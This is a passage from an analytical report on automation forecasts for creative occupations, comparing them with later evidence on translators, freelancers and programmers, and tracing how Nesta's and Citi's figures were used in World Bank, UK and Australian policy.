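Translation has the longest record, because usable machine translation arrived well before generative AI. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examines what happened after Google released its Translate app in 2010. In the underlying paper, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where more people used the app. Places that use it heavily may differ in other ways, so they also used an instrumental variable, something that affects use of the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and found a similar result. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), they estimated that the United States had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs as a result.

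The number of translators nearly stopped growing around 2010, and their pay began to slip relative to the average at about the same time, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. More recently, the number has fallen. The slowdown began about five years before Bakhshi and colleagues placed "authors, writers and translators" among Britain's highly creative occupations.

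Some evidence suggests that the job changed more than it shrank. The data company Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) reported that the number of job advertisements for translators had held stable, while demand for AI skills among them had doubled. But employers can keep advertising for translators even as more text is translated without them. Lightcast also published its figures only five months after ChatGPT appeared, too early to capture most of the effect of generative AI.

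### Illustrators and writers

For illustrators, the best evidence comes from online platforms where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs. In research summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic professions lost work and earnings after AI image generators appeared. Even those who did high-quality work were affected. Advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent, and some freelancers left the platform. *Creativity vs. Robots* would lead one to expect little effect on this kind of work.

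Demand for freelance writing and translation also fell, and Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest drops in short jobs. This may help explain why the number of employed writers still grew. A company can easily stop buying single articles or pictures, but a staff writer also interviews people, plans and revises, and can use AI for part of the work.

Freelance platforms are an early but unrepresentative indicator. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that they cover a small part of the labour market, have little regulation and mostly leave out work done in teams. The losses there are good evidence that AI can replace some paid creative work, but they don't show what share of all illustrators or writers will lose their livelihoods.

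### Programmers

Within the creative economy, Frey and Osborne (2013) were least consistent about software. They gave applications developers a 0.04 probability of automation, but also wrote that algorithms might learn from large databases of code and eventually improve on human programmers. None of their model's nine inputs could reflect that possibility. Speaking to Fortune (2015), Bakhshi still included programmers among the creative workers whose jobs had "a very high degree of resistance to automation".

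Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, provide the strongest evidence on what has happened since. They studied 5,414 large firms, which employ 38 per cent of American programmers, after GitHub Copilot launched for businesses in January 2023. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, separate from the Copilot chatbot. Early adopters were already hiring faster than other firms, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates on which firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. Firms can adopt a new tool more easily during a review, and they had set these dates before the assistant existed.

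A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted the assistant than firms still awaiting review, and they were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell by 29 per cent at firms that adopted the assistant because of the review, from about 55 workers a quarter to 39. Firms did not dismiss more people, and the number of technical staff did not change measurably in the first year.

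Almost all of the fall was among beginners. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40 per cent at these firms, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. This is the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had expected. AI helps novices most with a given task, but firms responded by hiring fewer of them. Similarly, in freelance work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for beginners.

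Payroll data show a comparable pattern across occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some of this fall may have other causes. Even at firms that never adopted GitHub Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of the workforce between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions. They also caution that juniors whom large firms no longer hire may find work at smaller ones.

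The work of those who remain is changing too. Raymond and Dillon found that firms shifted towards jobs that combine some coding with broader responsibility for design. People hired for experienced engineering posts had about 1.3 more years of experience than earlier hires, and more of them had advanced degrees. These results are for an assistant that completed lines of code and answered questions, and the data end in mid-2025. Broady and colleagues note that Spotify has since announced that AI writes the code for most of its developers, who only have to review it.

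## What did the reports recommend, and how did policymakers use them?

Most of the Citi series' policy advice is in the second report. Three Citi analysts, Ebrahim Rahbari, Tina Fordham and Tiia Lehto, wrote its main policy chapter, and the Oxford economist Craig Holmes covered education. Nesta published its recommendations in a brief that accompanied *Creativity vs. Robots*.

### Citi's advice

Better education was the obvious remedy, but Frey and colleagues were wary of simple proposals for improving it. They thought intermediate-level skills in science and technology were a risky investment and doubted that people could easily acquire non-cognitive skills. Many well-educated people were already working in jobs below their level of education. People would need to retrain during their careers, and schools, training providers and employers would have to coordinate more closely.

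Rahbari and colleagues didn't expect education to be enough. They cited evidence that much of the rise in American income inequality came from differences between firms, which workers can't remove by improving their own skills.

Rahbari and colleagues mainly proposed subsidising low-paid work through the tax system. Their model was the US Earned Income Tax Credit, which at the time paid up to about $6,000 a year to low earners with three or more children. Because only people with jobs receive it, it raises their income without discouraging them from working. Rahbari and colleagues wanted the credits to be larger and paid more often than once a year.

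They also wanted governments to take less tax from low wages. In Belgium, France and Hungary, a low-paid worker took home only about half of what the employer paid in wages and social contributions. If automation reduced what employers were willing to pay, half of that might not be enough to live on. They cited Britain, where employment grew rapidly after the government cut such taxes, as evidence that lower taxes help. But Britain also tightened its benefit rules at about the same time, so the example doesn't show how much the tax cuts contributed.

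Rahbari and colleagues preferred tax credits to higher minimum wages. They expected automation to reduce the value of people's work, in which case a higher minimum wage would put people out of a job. But they also expected employers to gain bargaining power, which strengthens the case for a minimum wage. When employers have enough bargaining power to pay people less than their work is worth, a minimum wage can raise pay without reducing employment. Rahbari and colleagues did not estimate which effect would be larger.

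The reports raised two doubts about a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It might weaken the incentive to contribute to society, and money might be a poor substitute for a job. One proposed answer was to combine the payment with job programmes and state-funded volunteering.

Nearly all of these recommendations would cost money. Rahbari and colleagues thought it sensible to tax the better-off more, but the average top rate of income tax in the OECD had fallen from 65.7 per cent in 1981 to 41.7 per cent in 2010. They saw little prospect of a global agreement on wealth taxes, which are hard to enforce when capital can move abroad. They also warned Citi's clients that abrupt tax changes were "a material risk for investors".

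### The client survey

Citi also surveyed its institutional clients. Some 64 per cent expected major challenges, for example for jobs or the distribution of wealth, yet 76 per cent called themselves techno-optimists. More than 96 per cent expected automation to speed up over the next five years. Of eleven policies, they rated investment in education highest, and they also rated support for entrepreneurs and help for jobseekers highly.

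These results are weak evidence of wider opinion. Institutional clients are organisations such as pension funds and asset managers, whose staff are mostly well paid and highly educated. These organisations may profit from automation as investors, and they would bear some of the higher taxes on capital that the survey asked about. Frey and colleagues also reported a survey of a broader but still privileged group, university graduates with high incomes who follow the news. More than half of them thought that business was changing too fast. The questions differ, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable, but Citi's clients may have been unusually optimistic even among the well-off.

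### The World Bank president's speech

Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, used the country figures in a speech at Brookings in Washington on 3 October 2016. In *The World Bank Group's Mission to End Extreme Poverty*, Kim (2016) said that automation threatened 69 per cent of jobs in India, 77 per cent in China and as many as 85 per cent in Ethiopia.

These are the unadjusted figures from the Citi report, published nine months earlier. Kim credited them to "research based on World Bank data", although the Bank's own researchers had made the estimates. He did not mention their adjusted figures, which roughly halved Ethiopia's share. He also said the research had "predicted" these shares, when it had only estimated what was technically possible.

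Kim gave the figures just after saying that some developing countries might be unable to follow richer ones from farming to light manufacturing and then to large-scale industry. "If this is true", he said, the Bank needed to understand which paths to growth would remain open to them, and to adapt its approach to infrastructure. He also wanted these countries to spend more on health, education and skills, especially for young children.

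To argue for that spending, he pointed out that 159 million children under five were stunted, and cited a study of how much faster Latin America might have grown if its pupils had learned as much as those in East Asia. This argument did not depend on the automation figures. The decisions he announced or described, such as cheap finance for countries that host refugees and a new form of pandemic insurance, were made for other reasons. He did not link any decision by the Bank to the 69, 77 or 85 per cent figures in the speech.

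The press made the figures sound firmer. The Indian news site Rediff (2016) quoted Kim's description of the research. *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift* (Edwards, 2016) credited the figures to the World Bank, which was more accurate than Kim's wording. *Automation Will Rob India Of 69 Per Cent Of Jobs*, in the Indian magazine Swarajya, presented them as a forecast that India "will lose" those jobs.

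### Nesta's million jobs

In their April 2015 brief, Bakhshi and Windsor called on the next British government to commit to one million new creative jobs by 2030. Britain had 1.8 million creative jobs at the time, so the target meant growth of about 3 per cent a year. They set it by projecting forward the growth rate since 1997, and used the automation research as a reason to think the new jobs would last.

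They made five recommendations:

- **Education.** Schools should stop separating the arts from the sciences. The English Baccalaureate, a set of core subjects by which the government judges schools, should include an arts subject.
- **Creative clusters.** A £100 million fund should support groups of creative businesses outside London, with matching money from companies and local bodies.
- **Broadband.** Another £100 million should go on testing ultrafast connections and new uses for them.
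- **Arts funding.** Public funders should spend at least 1 per cent of their budgets on research and development, and the largest should put £10 million a year into trying out new kinds of finance.
- **Video games.** The industry should have its own distributor of National Lottery money, as film does.

None of these recommendations follows from the Nesta report's finding that 87 per cent of highly creative workers were at low or no risk from automation. Nesta had first asked for an arts subject in the Baccalaureate in January 2011, more than two years before Frey and Osborne's working paper. The automation research gave Nesta a new argument for policies it already supported.

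Bakhshi and Windsor also presented the target as an investment in workers' wellbeing, but their own evidence only partly supports this. A study for Nesta had linked jobs in arts, crafts and design to higher wellbeing, and jobs in IT, publishing, advertising and film to lower wellbeing. Computer programming and computer consultancy were the two industries that employed the most people in creative occupations, so continued growth might well add many jobs linked to lower wellbeing.

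### The Bazalgette review

Two years later the 87 per cent figure appeared in official policy papers. The business and culture secretaries had asked the television executive Peter Bazalgette to review the creative industries and suggest terms for a "sector deal", an agreement between government and an industry on how to help it grow. In *Independent Review of the Creative Industries*, Bazalgette (2017) cited *Creativity vs. Robots* twice for the figure. He argued that creative workers' share of the workforce would probably rise steadily because they were so resistant to automation.

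The figure can't support that conclusion, because a machine's inability to do a job doesn't create demand for people to do it. The 87 per cent figure also applies to the Nesta report's own "highly creative" group, which includes scientists, engineers and schoolteachers, while Bazalgette was writing about industries such as film, fashion and advertising. Nearly half of the jobs in those industries are support jobs in occupations that don't count as creative. Bazalgette also left out Bakhshi and colleagues' warning that jobs considered creative today may not be so tomorrow.

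The UK government's press release on the Bazalgette review (2017) said that the report "finds" the 87 per cent figure, which made a charity's modelling result look like the conclusion of an official review. The CBI, a business lobby group, later applied the figure to all jobs in the creative industries, including support staff.

Bazalgette also said that roughly a million new creative jobs were possible by 2030. His wording is almost identical to Bakhshi and Windsor's, but his footnote cites a projection from official labour statistics, not Nesta. His projection started later and ended in the same year, so he may have borrowed their figure or made a new calculation that happened to give the same round number.

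### The Sector Deal

A month before the government announced its decision, Nesta and the Creative Industries Council, a joint government-industry body, forecast 1,000 new creative jobs a week over the next decade. IFACCA relayed the forecast to arts councils around the world in *Creative industries create 1000 new robot proof jobs* (2018). "Robot proof" is a much stronger claim than the Nesta report's "low risk".

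The UK government's *Creative Industries Sector Deal* (2018) followed in March, with more than £150 million from government and business together. It describes the creative industries as "proving resilient" to automation, but gives no figure for this, and *Creativity vs. Robots* is not in its list of references. The policies changed considerably between Nesta's brief and the final agreement:

| Subject | Bakhshi and Windsor, 2015 | Bazalgette, 2017 | UK government, 2018 |
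|---|---|---|---|
| Creative clusters | £100m fund | £500m fund over five years | £20m fund over two years, and £64m for partnerships with universities |
| Video games | Own Lottery distributor | £23.7m over five years | £1.5m |
| Young people | Arts subject in the English Baccalaureate | Careers campaign and more Saturday clubs | Up to £2m for careers and apprenticeships |
| Broadband | £100m for ultrafast trials | Left to others | Nothing new in the Deal |

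The £64 million includes at least £25 million from industry. The government was already spending on fast broadband through its wider industrial strategy, for reasons unrelated to creative jobs.

Nesta influenced the Deal mostly through other research. Ministers cited its finding that small creative firms needed help to grow, and the Deal uses Nesta's map of 47 creative clusters to argue for investment outside London. The partnerships with universities also came with a new Policy and Evidence Centre for the creative industries. Nesta's *Why the UK needs one million new creative jobs by 2030*, a web version of the 2015 brief, lists Bakhshi as the Centre's director. The automation figures helped Bazalgette make the case for a deal, but there is no evidence that they changed any sum or policy in it.

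The Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, later cited the 2015 report for the claim that creative jobs should be more resilient, alongside the Deal's forecast of 600,000 new jobs by 2023.

### Progress towards the million

Nobody publishes a running total against Nesta's target. Unlike the target, the official headline figures include support staff in the creative industries and leave out people such as designers at car makers. DCMS (2025) counted 2,409,000 jobs in the creative industries in 2024, 14.7 per cent more than in 2019, while jobs in the whole economy grew by 1.5 per cent. There was no statistically significant change from 2023.

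The Sector Deal gives both kinds of count for 2016, which allows a rough comparison. There were then 2.12 million jobs in creative occupations, already about 320,000 more than Nesta's baseline. The creative industries had 1.96 million jobs, so they grew by 23 per cent from 2016 to 2024. If creative occupations grew at the same rate, they reached about

2.12 million × 1.23 = 2.61 million

in 2024, or some 800,000 above the baseline. On this estimate Britain was ahead of schedule, with six years left to find the last 200,000. The true figure could be a good deal lower if creative work outside the creative industries grew more slowly.

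The Deal's own forecast of 600,000 more jobs in the creative industries was less accurate, as the number rose by only about 450,000 between 2016 and 2024, a longer period than the forecast covered.

All these numbers have become less reliable. They come from a household survey that fewer people now answer, and in August 2025 the statistics regulator suspended the series' accreditation at DCMS's request. The newest DCMS release, for 2025, puts all the department's sectors except tourism at 12.1 per cent of British jobs, compared with 11.7 per cent a year earlier. With data this weak, a small change in creative work would be hard to detect.

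### Australia's paper on creative skills

The Australian Government's *Creative skills for the future economy* (2019) argued that creative skills are particularly resistant to automation and that demand for them will probably grow. Its discussion of automation drew on Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper and on Nesta's *The Future of Skills* (2017), by Bakhshi, Osborne and two others, rather than on *Creativity vs. Robots*.

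They misquoted the 47 per cent as a share of American occupations, when it is a share of jobs. Otherwise, they were more careful than their British counterparts. They listed that figure next to the 9 per cent that Arntz and colleagues had estimated for the OECD, and next to a study that found computers had not reduced the total amount of work in Australia. They also reported that *The Future of Skills* placed about seven in ten British and American workers in occupations with an uncertain future.

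No decision resulting from the paper can be traced to these figures. It was a consultation document, and a disclaimer on its second page says it does not commit the government to any course of action.

Its argument is also partly circular. The officials identified creative skills by looking at the qualifications of people in creative occupations. They took their list of those occupations from researchers at Queensland University of Technology, who had applied a test devised at Nesta. Under that test, an occupation counts as creative if it meets at least four of five criteria, one of which is that it resists automation.
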